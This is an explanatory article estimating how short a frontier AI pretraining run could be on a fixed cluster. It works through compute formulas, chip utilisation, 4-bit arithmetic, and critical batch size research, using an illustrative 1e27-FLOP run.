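# How short a large AI training run could be on a fixed cluster

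## What a training run does and what fixes its length

A large language model is a neural network with hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training. In training, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. Repeating this over trillions of fragments takes tens of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as GPUs) and, for the largest models, months. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, needed around 16,000 GPUs for about two months, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an article by the research group Epoch AI. The first Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, needed eight GPUs for twelve hours. The wall-clock time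 of a run is the calendar time from start to end, as opposed to the chip-hours it uses.

The shortest possible training time on a given set of chips, assuming unlimited engineering effort, matters most to people who study a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI speeds up its own progress through better software on unchanged hardware. A better training method produces a better model only after somebody trains a model with it, so if AI systems find improvements quickly, training time may limit how fast AI improves. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025), a rough research note, assumes that a leading model currently takes three months to train and expects runs to shorten as methods improve, provided developers can parallelise training enough. If they cannot, retraining could slow an explosion much more. Whether they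 can depends on which parts of a run have to happen one after another.

### One optimizer step

A run is a long sequence of optimizer steps. Each step updates the weights once, using one batch of data.

The batch is a collection of text sequences split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The batch size is the number of tokens in it. Epoch AI gives a batch size of 4 million for both GPT-3 and Falcon-180B, two older large models. The cluster divides the sequences among groups of accelerators, each group with its own copy of the weights.

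The next step is the forward pass. The network is a stack of layers, and in each layer the chips multiply the numbers that represent a token by that layer's weight matrices. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so a token must go through the layers in order. Different tokens can be processed in parallel because the training text already exists, which lets the network predict the next token at every position in the batch at once. It cannot do this when it writes new text. Chips can also divide a single large matrix multiplication among themselves. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token, and comparing these with the real text gives the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were.

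The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse. For every weight, it computes a gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Each layer needs a result from the layer above it, so this order is fixed too. The backward pass for a token also cannot start until its forward pass has ended.

At this point each group of chips has a gradient from only its own share of the tokens, so the groups add their gradients together in an exchange called an all-reduce. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculate that each chip must receive about two numbers for every number the chips are summing, and that this ratio hardly changes between ten chips and ten thousand. Some of the exchange can overlap with the arithmetic, because the gradients of the last layers are ready before the backward pass reaches the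 early ones.

Finally, the optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights. This step is the easiest to divide among chips, because the change to one weight barely depends on the changes to the others. But the next batch's forward pass can't start until the new weights are ready.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the two orderings that remain "serial dependencies", one between batches and one between layers. In a model with 100 layers, each step contains 200 passes through a layer, which must happen in order however many chips are available. As on an assembly line, one chip can work on layer 50 for one slice of the batch while another works on layer 1 for the next slice. This helps keep the chips busy, but no single slice gets through any sooner. The dependency between batches is less strict, since a developer can put more text into each step and take fewer steps, up to the critical batch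 size. Beyond that size, more data per step saves few further steps.

### How much arithmetic a token needs

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that a run performs. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. For language models a short formula gives the total closely enough for most purposes:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

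The 6 comes from the step just described. In the forward pass, each weight used on a token takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass does two of the same size. One computes the gradient for the weights, and the other computes the gradient for the layer's input, which the layer below needs. That makes three multiplications and three additions per weight per token, or 6 FLOP.

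Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula leaves out the simple functions applied to each number between matrix multiplications, the conversion of tokens into numbers and back, and the scoring part of attention, the mechanism by which one token's representation draws on other tokens in the sequence. The last omission matters most. The computation needed for attention scoring per token grows with the length of the sequence, and it stays small only while sequences are much shorter than the layers are wide, which they say is true for most of training. A run on very long documents would need more than 6 FLOP per parameter per token, unless its designers used a form of attention that takes less computation.

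"Active" parameters are the weights used to process one token. In a dense model, all the weights are active. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. The total number of parameters can then be several times the active number. Only the active parameters enter the arithmetic, but the chips must store all the parameters and combine their gradients. Experts in the same layer run in parallel, so adding experts makes a model bigger without lengthening the chain of layers. This works well if the router spreads tokens evenly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume it does and call the assumption optimistic. An accelerator holding an expert that received far more tokens than the others would delay the rest of its layer.

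A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that increasing both together, at about 20 tokens per parameter, gave the best results for the compute used. People call this the Chinchilla ratio, after the model they trained to demonstrate it. At this ratio, the formula makes compute equal to 120 times the square of the parameter count, so four times the compute can train a model twice as large on twice as much text.

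Many later runs use more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 40 for each parameter. The Chinchilla ratio is based only on training compute, and a smaller model trained on more text needs less compute to run for every user afterwards. Training on more text also takes more sequential steps at the same training compute and batch size.

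### Why extra chips stop helping

Doing the same job faster by spreading it over more chips is called strong scaling, and Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, sets its limit. If a fraction s of a job cannot be shared out, then n chips speed it up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

A job that needs 100 hours on one chip, including one hour of strictly sequential work, takes at least an hour on any number of chips. With 100 chips, the other 99 hours of work take about one hour, so the whole job takes about 2 hours, 50 times faster than on one chip. With 1,000 chips, it takes 1.1 hours, 91 times faster than on one chip, but the chips are idle about nine tenths of the time.

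The law is easy to overlook because AI developers have successfully added chips for years, mostly to run larger jobs. Llama 3.1 trained on 16,000 GPUs, compared with eight for the first Transformer, and its run lasted about 120 times as long. When the job grows with the cluster, the sequential part becomes a smaller share of the whole, and the chips stay busy. Adding chips to a job of fixed size is much harder, and frontier developers have had little reason to try it at full size.

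Most of the training time that is hard to reduce by dividing the work among more chips is spent waiting for data to arrive from a chip's own memory or from another chip. The wait depends on bandwidth, the amount of data that can move per second, and latency, the delay before even the smallest message arrives. Adding bandwidth is like hiring a second lorry to supply a supermarket two hours from its warehouse. The supermarket can receive twice as many groceries each day, but a box of eggs ordered at noon will still arrive at two, because the drive time, which corresponds to latency, has not changed.

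The time for a message is roughly the latency plus the message's size divided by the bandwidth. Epoch AI uses 9 microseconds as a reasonable latency for an exchange between chips. Over a link that carries 100 gigabytes per second, an assumed round number, a 0.9-megabyte message would take another 9 microseconds to transmit, so the wait for a much smaller message is nearly all latency. Spreading a job over more chips makes its messages smaller, so latency becomes a larger share of the wait. According to Epoch AI, a developer can push past a bandwidth limit by accepting more idle time on the chips, but latency puts an upper bound on the run that adding chips does not raise.

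### What is fixed, and what counts as the run

A developer with a fixed cluster cannot buy more chips, which is how developers have normally obtained more compute. It can speed up a run only by giving the run more of the chips it already owns or by raising their utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic speed that the run achieves.

The first can matter a good deal in practice, because the final training run uses a modest part of a laboratory's compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at around $5 billion in 2024, and the cost of training GPT-4.5 at somewhat under $500 million. A laboratory in a hurry could halt its experiments and assign their chips to one run, if the run could use them.

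Figures for total capacity don't show how short a single run could be. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many runs the size of GPT-4's a single site could complete in a month. Lee was counting runs done in parallel, which need no more sequential speed than one run does, so dividing the month by twenty doesn't show that GPT-4 could be trained in a day and a half.

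A training run begins with a long pretraining stage, in which the model predicts text as described above. Post-training follows, and now consists mostly of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its weights shift towards whatever earned a good score. Until recently, post-training barely affected the length of a run. Epoch AI reports that most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until around September 2024, when new methods for "reasoning" models made extra post-training worthwhile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's September 2026 model, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together, but does not give the split of compute among them.

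The wall-clock time of a run covers both stages and excludes the experiments before and the testing after. The gap between the end of training and release can be long. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022. OpenAI released it the following March, and halving the length of the run would not have halved that gap of about seven months.

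### An illustrative run

A single worked example helps to keep the quantities in proportion. The values below are assumptions about a run near today's frontier, and every figure calculated for it is plain arithmetic on them, since no developer has published a specification like this. (The notation 1e27 means a 1 followed by 27 zeros.)

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 1e27 FLOP |
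| Training text | 1e14 tokens (100 trillion) |
| Active parameters | about 1.7 trillion |
| Layers | 100 |
| Accelerators | 100,000 |
| Peak speed of each | 2.5e15 FLOP per second |
| Sustained speed of each, at 40% utilisation | 1e15 FLOP per second |

The first three rows are consistent, since 6 × 1.7e12 × 1e14 is 1.02e27. One token takes about 1e13 FLOP, so each accelerator processes roughly 100 tokens per second. The run uses 59 tokens per active parameter, about three times the Chinchilla ratio of 20. A run with the same compute at the Chinchilla ratio would train a model of 2.9 trillion active parameters on 58 trillion tokens of text, and would need about 40% fewer steps at any given batch size.

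The example run is close in size to the largest run with a public estimate. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra at nearly 1e27 calculations, against 2.1e25 for GPT-4, and says both figures are estimates because companies do not disclose the details. The Astra figure appears to cover all stages of training. If so, Astra's pretraining alone was smaller than the example's, perhaps by a lot. Before Astra, the largest run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26.

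The cluster's size is realistic too. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave about the same number and said that 400,000 were planned for what comes next. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so the example will probably look small soon.

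The parameter count is the least certain entry, because developers keep it secret. As a rough check, the forum post *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) estimates that the compute-optimal model for 100,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips has about 1 trillion active parameters, and that this number grows with the square root of compute. The post also treats 400,000 newer chips as having ten times the compute of those 100,000 H100s, which implies that each newer chip has 2.5 times the compute of an H100. By the same reasoning, the compute-optimal model for 100,000 newer chips would have about 1.6 trillion active parameters (1 trillion times the square root of 2.5).

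## The time the arithmetic alone requires

The least time that a run's arithmetic allows is its compute-limited time:

time = training compute / (number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation)

At 40% utilisation, the illustrative run's accelerators together sustain 1e20 FLOP per second, so its 1e27 FLOP takes 1e7 seconds, or about 116 days. At 100% utilisation it would take 46 days, and a million chips at 40% would need about 12 days. The formula assumes that the work divides evenly over any number of chips, so it fails once a cluster has more chips than the run can keep busy.

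The estimate holds up well on the one large recent run whose developer has published enough to check it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a mixture-of-experts model from the AI company Reflection with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips. Six times the active parameters times the tokens is 3.3e24 FLOP, which those chips would finish in 2.8 days at their peak speed. Reflection measured an average utilisation of 18%, which raises the estimate to 15.5 days. Only 77% of the calendar time went into steps that the finished model kept, mostly because of failures and restarts, and accounting for this raises the estimate to 20.2 days, compared with the 21.9 days the run actually took.

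The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to choose. A developer in a hurry can change four of them.

### More of the chips

The time falls in proportion to the number of chips assigned, and OpenAI, like at least two smaller developers, spends only a modest part of its research compute on final runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

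The possible speed-up is smaller than the tenfold that 10% suggests, because these are shares of roughly a year's spending and a run does not last a year. Suppose a single run used 10% of a year's budget in three months. If spending was steady, the run occupied about 40% of the research chips during that time, and halting everything else would have made it 2.5 times faster. Denain and Wu add that experiments usually keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably accounted for a larger share of the FLOP performed than of the spending.

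A company could also move chips from serving customers to the training run, though it would lose revenue. At OpenAI in 2024, this would have freed fewer chips than pausing experiments, which used most of the company's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

### Busier chips

Raising utilisation from 40% to 100% would make a run 2.5 times faster, but nobody gets close to 100%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a research project that trained models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on 80 and 160 GPUs, reached 39–42%. Beam ran at 21% in steady operation and averaged 18% including the slow warm-up after each restart. Beam's utilisation is probably lower partly because it uses mixture-of-experts layers. In each of these layers, chips must send each token's data to the chips that hold the chosen experts and then collect the results, which small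 dense models don't need to do. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for runs on the H800, an NVIDIA chip with the same peak speed as the older H100 but slower memory and connections.

The illustrative run's 40% is therefore near the top of what developers report. At Beam's 18%, the same run would take 257 days.

Engineers raise utilisation by removing one delay after another. Reflection found that a routine for rescaling numbers between layers used so much of each chip that communication meant to run at the same time had to wait. Replacing the routine cut the time per step by 10%. NVIDIA listed similar changes for its June 2026 entry in MLPerf, an industry benchmark for training speed whose test models included DeepSeek-V3. Taking the CPU out of the control loop and merging operations so that data stayed on the chip gained more than 8%. Better overlap between expert communication and arithmetic gained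 another 8%, a faster router and related changes 5%, and a more even division of layers among groups of chips 4%. If NVIDIA's four gains multiply, they come to about 27%.

With unlimited engineering effort, a developer could plausibly raise the utilization of a large mixture-of-experts run from 20% to around 40%. The 46 days is a lower bound on the run's length with 16-bit arithmetic, and a poor forecast of how long the run would actually take.

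### Arithmetic with fewer bits

Using fewer bits per number lets a chip do more multiplications per second and reduces the data it has to move. Developers long did most training arithmetic in 16-bit numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), by NVIDIA researchers, lists speeds for the company's recent chips. Compared with 16-bit arithmetic, peak speed is twice as high in 8 bits, and in 4 bits it is four times as high on the GB200 and six times as high on the newer GB300.

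In NVIDIA's four-bit format, NVFP4, the only values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor, stored more precisely, that multiplies these values to fit the block's range. The training program also rounds gradients up or down at random, with odds that make the errors average out. It keeps the master copy of the weights in 32 bits because rounding would otherwise erase the small changes from each step.

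In practice the gain is much less than four or six times, partly because some layers can't use the format. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) found in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* that an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in 4-bit became unstable after 300 billion tokens, and that keeping the last 15% of the network in 16-bit prevented this. If 15% of the arithmetic stays at the old speed, Amdahl's law cuts the maximum speedup from 4 times to about 2.8 on the GB200 and from 6 times to about 3.4 on the GB300. The chip also spends time scaling and packing the numbers before each multiplication, which 16-bit training doesn't require.

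Measured speed-ups are lower still. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports training 8-billion-parameter models at 18,800 tokens per second per GPU in 16-bit. NVIDIA's standard 4-bit software reached 27,600, or 1.5 times the 16-bit speed, and custom code that packs and multiplies in one operation reached 37,900, or 2.0 times. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* puts the gain from low-precision formats at up to about 1.6 times over 16-bit. In NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*, 512 GB300 chips using 4-bit finished a benchmark 1.9 times faster than 512 GB200 chips using 8-bit, but some of that gain comes from the newer chip. A twofold gain would shorten the illustrative run to 58 days.

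Training in 4-bit precision makes a model slightly less accurate. Hu's 4-bit models ended with a training loss 0.87% to 2.11% above the 16-bit model's. Agrusa and colleagues, training on a trillion tokens, narrowed the gap to about 0.8% on a mixture-of-experts model and 1.2% on a dense one. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter test model, trained on 10 trillion tokens, scored nearly the same as an 8-bit version on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style benchmark (62.58% against 62.62%).

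The largest public example is a 2026 NVIDIA model with 55 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the model's loss was within 0.4% of 16-bit training on average. The run used about 6.6e24 FLOP, around 150 times less than the illustrative run. About 8 trillion tokens in, the loss shot up. The engineers traced this to a separate change they had made to save communication time, which was to sum some gradients in 16 bits instead of 32. They undid the change and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Training broke down again at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to 16-bit did not fix it, the team never found the cause, and they ended up shortening the planned run.

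Short trials don't reliably catch such problems. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. A developer who picks the fastest format without a long trial may have to repeat weeks of training.

### Less arithmetic for the same result

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of about 3 per year, with a confidence interval from 2 to 6. At the central rate, one year of progress would shorten the illustrative run from 116 days to 39 for a model of equal quality. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) relied on a lower rate, a factor of about 1.7 per year, based on a 44-fold gain over seven years in image recognition rather than language.

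This saving has no known limit, whereas the chips, their utilisation and the number format each have one. But somebody has to find the improvement before the run starts.

### How long real runs have taken

Epoch AI has duration estimates for 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute at release. Their training time grew about 1.4-fold per year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), doubling roughly every two years. Few developers publish the number of chips, the training time and the number of tokens for the same run. The table gives four runs for which all three are available. The last column is calculated from the formula, using each chip's peak 16-bit throughput.

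| Run | Chips | Tokens | Actual length | Length at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | about 16,000 | about 15 trillion | about 2 months | 27 days |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 | 23.8 trillion | 21.9 days | 2.8 days |
| 3B model, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) | 160 | 500 billion | 40 hours | 16 hours |
| 1.7B model, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) | 80 | 100 billion | 9.9 hours | 3.6 hours |

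Llama 3.1's two-month training run implies that Meta's chips averaged about 44% of peak, including interruptions, which is very good compared with the other figures here.

None of these lengths is a minimum, because in each case the developer chose how many chips to use. Llama 3.1 needed about 3.6e25 FLOP, which the illustrative cluster could perform in a little over four days. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 GPUs and used about 10,500 for the later reinforcement learning. With all 10,500 and the same utilisation, pretraining would have taken about 13 days. Runs also grew longer in years when chips became faster and clusters larger, because developers used the extra capacity for bigger runs instead of finishing the same runs sooner.

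Developers also do not seem to choose the length by careful calculation. Sevilla and colleagues worked out the most profitable length of a run when hardware and software keep improving, assuming that developers seek the most compute per dollar by a deadline. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a 2023 project by students working with Epoch AI, tested that assumption on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months. The average run used a GPU model about two and a half years old, and the students found no sign that developers were trading length against better hardware. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the students that they did not plan runs that way. This evidence predates the largest clusters, and a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on one run may plan more carefully. Even so, the length of a past run mostly reflects the size of the model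 the company wanted and the number of chips it was willing to commit.

### Where estimates go wrong

The commonest error is to treat peak speed as sustained speed. For Beam that gives 2.8 days, about an eighth of the real length.

A subtler mistake is to combine a peak speed in one precision with a utilisation measured against another. Researchers follow two conventions. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) divides the speed achieved by the chip's peak in the precision the run used. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) divides by the 16-bit peak even for 8-bit runs, so that its figures are comparable with one another. Under the second convention, one of Hu's 4-bit runs reached 86.3%, but that is only 22% of the chip's 4-bit peak, which is four times higher. Applying the usual 40% to NVIDIA's advertised 4-bit speed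 for the GB300, 15e15 FLOP per second, gives 19 days for the illustrative run. At twice the speed of a 16-bit run, which is about what Hu measured, it takes 58 days.

Utilisation figures also differ in which operations they count. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results from the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. The chips do this extra work, but 6 × active parameters × tokens leaves it out. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 GPUs that had 26% utilisation by the usual formula and 34% by the chips' counters. Recomputation accounted for most of the difference. The 26% figure is the right one to use with the formula, because 34% would make the run look about a quarter shorter than it was.

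The arithmetic for a mixture-of-experts model depends on its active parameters, the ones it uses on any one token, but people sometimes multiply by total parameters instead. Beam has 21 times as many total parameters as active ones, so this mistake would turn its 15.5 days of arithmetic into 333 days.

Benchmark times understate how long a full training run takes. NVIDIA's June 2026 results include a 7.07-minute time for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GPUs, but the benchmark stops when the model reaches a set quality target. In that time, even at their full 4-bit peak, those GPUs could have performed less than a thousandth of the arithmetic in Meta's actual run.

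## How many steps must follow one another

Because each optimizer step has to wait for the one before, a run takes at least its number of steps times the shortest possible step, however many chips it uses. The number of steps is a simple division:

steps = training tokens / batch size

The illustrative run has 1e14 tokens. At 4 million tokens per batch, the size used for GPT-3, it takes 25 million steps. Doubling the batch halves the number of steps, but a single update can only move the weights a short way in one direction, so a model trained on all the text in one step would learn almost nothing. The length of a run thus depends partly on how large the batch can grow before the extra tokens improve each step too little to justify the added computation.

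### Noise in the gradient

Each training step estimates the true gradient, which is the average over all the text the model could train on, from a batch sampled from that text. Doubling the batch halves the variance of the estimate. This helps a great deal when the estimate is mostly noise, but little when it is already nearly exact, because two different batches would then give almost the same gradient.

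McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where the change happens. Suppose the optimizer moves the weights against the estimated gradient by an amount ε, the learning rate. For small moves, the expected change in the loss is approximately

−ε|G|² + ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) / B)

Here G is the true gradient, B is the batch size, H describes the curvature of the loss (how fast the gradient itself changes as the weights move), and Σ describes how much the gradients of single examples scatter around G. The first term is the gain from going downhill. The second is the penalty for overshooting. Part of that penalty comes from curvature along the true gradient, which remains at any batch size, and part comes from noise, which shrinks as B grows. With the best choice of ε, the loss falls by

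gain per step = maximum gain / (1 + noise scale / B)

where the gradient noise scale is tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG. It is a number of training examples, which for a language model means tokens.

A batch a tenth the size of the noise scale gets 9% of the maximum gain per step, a batch equal to the noise scale gets 50%, and a batch ten times as large as the noise scale gets 91%. The first tenfold increase therefore makes each step 5.5 times as useful, but the second makes it only 1.8 times as useful.

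The noise scale usually rises during training. Early on, nearly all text pushes the weights in the same direction (towards common words and basic grammar, for example), so a small sample is enough to estimate the gradient. Later, the true gradient shrinks while the variation between examples stays about as large, so estimating it takes more tokens.

McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged that the derivation makes "many unfounded assumptions". It covers only one step ahead, assumes a perfectly tuned learning rate, and describes plain gradient descent. Language model developers mostly use Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the size of the change for each weight separately.

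### What fewer steps cost

Averaged over a whole run, the formula becomes a trade-off between steps and data:

(S / Smin − 1) × (E / Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps a run takes to reach a given loss, and E is the number of tokens it processes on the way. Smin is the number of steps it would need with an unlimited batch, and Emin is the number of tokens it would need with a very small one. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as Emin / Smin. Because E is S times the batch size, the curve splits into two simpler formulas:

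S = Smin × (1 + critical size / batch size)

E = Emin × (1 + batch size / critical size)

| Batch size ÷ critical size | Steps ÷ Smin | Tokens ÷ Emin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps, Smin, and twice the minimum amount of data. Tripling the batch from there cuts the steps by a third and doubles the data. No batch, however large, reduces the number of steps below Smin.

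A developer with money for more chips may accept this trade, since the extra chips can do the extra arithmetic. On a fixed cluster it is often a bad trade. Training compute rises in proportion to the tokens, so a larger batch makes the run longer where arithmetic is the limit. Suppose the illustrative run needs 1e14 tokens with a batch a tenth of the critical size. At the critical size, it would need 1.8 times as many tokens and take about 210 days instead of 116, despite having 5.5 times fewer steps. At three times the critical size, it would take about 420 days.

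On this curve, training on a fixed cluster finishes soonest when the batch's arithmetic takes as long as the shortest possible step. A smaller batch leaves the chips idle for part of each step, and a larger one takes more total computation to reach the same loss.

The curve is wrong about very small batches. As Schaipp (2026) points out in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, it implies that a batch of one uses data most efficiently, whereas in experiments with AdamW the best batch size grows with the number of training tokens. Below that size, a smaller batch requires both more steps and more data, so a run meant to be short should use at least that batch size.

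### What the experiments found

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on image recognition, language and games, training at many batch sizes and tuning the learning rate separately for each. The critical size ranged from 20 images, for a small network that compressed photographs of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations, for an agent playing the video game Dota 2. The curve fitted most tasks well. The noise scale, which takes little computation to measure during a single run, predicted the critical size only to within about a factor of ten. The only language model they tested was a single-layer LSTM, an older type of network.

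*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) repeated the measurement on Transformers. Two models of different sizes had the same critical batch size at the same loss. The critical batch size doubled with every 13% fall in the loss, and reached 1 to 2 million tokens at the end of training for the largest models, which had about 1.5 billion parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded from these fits that the critical batch size grows as compute to the power 0.24 and the minimum number of steps as compute to the power 0.03. A run with a million times more compute would then need only 1.5 times as many steps. This conclusion depended on their result that developers should use most new compute for larger models and little for more text, which Hoffmann and colleagues overturned in 2022. If tokens grow as the square root of compute, as the Chinchilla ratio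 implies, the same batch growth makes the number of steps rise about 36-fold for a million times more compute. Kaplan and colleagues also said that they were not especially confident in their critical batch sizes far outside the range they had measured.

Model size and data usually grow together, so it is hard to tell which raises the critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text, using batches of up to 8.4 million tokens, and counted the steps each batch size needed to match the loss of a small-batch run. They defined the critical size as the batch at which a run takes 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict. By their fits, it rose from about 380,000 tokens for the smallest model, trained on 1.7 billion tokens, to 1.3 million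 for the largest, trained on 25 billion. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding Critical Batch Sizes*, reported that doubling the batch kept halving the steps up to about 1.05 million tokens.

Zhang and colleagues then trained larger models on the amount of text suited to a 151-million-parameter model, and the critical batch size hardly changed. When they kept the model at 302 million parameters and varied the text from about a quarter of the Chinchilla amount to four times it, the critical batch size grew almost as fast as when model and text grew together. More data therefore caused most of the growth. This helps a developer who wants a short run, because the runs with the most text, which would otherwise need the most steps, can also use the largest batches.

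Some researchers define the critical batch size as the one at which training needs 20% more data than the minimum. This is much stricter than the definition of McCandlish and colleagues, who allow twice the minimum. On the theoretical curve, the 20% overhead occurs at a fifth of the McCandlish critical size, so two researchers could correctly report critical sizes five times apart for the same run. The stricter definition is more useful on a fixed cluster, where 20% more data takes 20% more time.

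### Raising the batch during the run

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical batch size changes during the training of OLMo 1B and 7B, two language models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. They resumed training from copies saved at different points, using several batch sizes for another 2 billion tokens each. They defined the critical size as the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses at smaller sizes.

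For both models, the critical batch size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. The noise scale at the same points was too low by several orders of magnitude, and for the 7B model it did not follow the same pattern. That counts against using the noise scale to choose a batch size. The steps-versus-data curve is better supported, because Kaplan and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, fitted it directly to counts of steps.

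If the critical size starts low, a large fixed batch wastes data early in the run and a small one wastes steps later. Batch warm-up avoids both by starting with a small batch and increasing it during the run. Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 608 billion tokens, and then on another 50 billion while lowering the learning rate to zero. In their warm-up run, the batch started at 4.2 million tokens and doubled after 168 billion tokens of training and again after 503 billion.

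| Batch size | Steps saved | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million throughout | 0% | 2.5486 |
| Warm-up from 4.2 to 16.8 million | 43% | 2.5433 |
| 16.8 million throughout | 75% | 2.5506 |

The warm-up run had the lowest loss, but the differences are tiny. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing only the random seed moves the loss by roughly 0.02, several times more than any gap in the table. On a set of question-answering and similar tasks, the loss of the model trained with the large fixed batch was about 2% higher than the small-batch model's, with the warm-up model in between. A developer who cared mainly about speed might well choose the large fixed batch.

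The saving from warm-up could also exceed 43% in a long run, because the doublings would come earlier relative to the run's length. On a 4-trillion-token run, the length of OLMo 1B's original training, the same schedule would save about 70% of the steps, assuming that a batch of 16.8 million tokens remained safe to the end.

Developers have adopted the idea for larger models. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) derives a batch size schedule from the theory of how learning rate and batch size interact. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), from NVIDIA, reports that increasing the batch size early in training let Muon, a newer optimizer, use batches two to three times as large as those of an AdamW baseline without a worse loss.

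### How fast the critical size grows

Nobody has published a critical batch size measured on 1e14 tokens, so any figure for the illustrative run is an extrapolation, and the published growth rates differ.

Epoch AI assumed the slowest growth in batch size. Using the theory of McCandlish and colleagues, it assumed that batch size grows as the cube root of the number of parameters. Under Chinchilla scaling, where parameters grow as the square root of compute, this is compute to the power 1/6. Zhang and colleagues found that batch size grows as tokens to the power 0.47, equivalent to compute to the power 0.235. The fastest growth comes from a fit by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) gives as 0.2920 times compute to the power 0.3271.

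The rates look similar, but they compound. A run with 100 times the compute and ten times the tokens would use the following:

| Assumed growth of batch size | Increase in batch size | Increase in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to the 1/6 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| Tokens to the 0.47 | 3.0 times | 3.4 times |
| Compute to the 0.33 | 4.5 times | 2.2 times |

Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. DeepSeek fitted the optimal batch size, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training. The critical batch size is by definition larger. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), of the chip company Cerebras, fitted a separate law for each.

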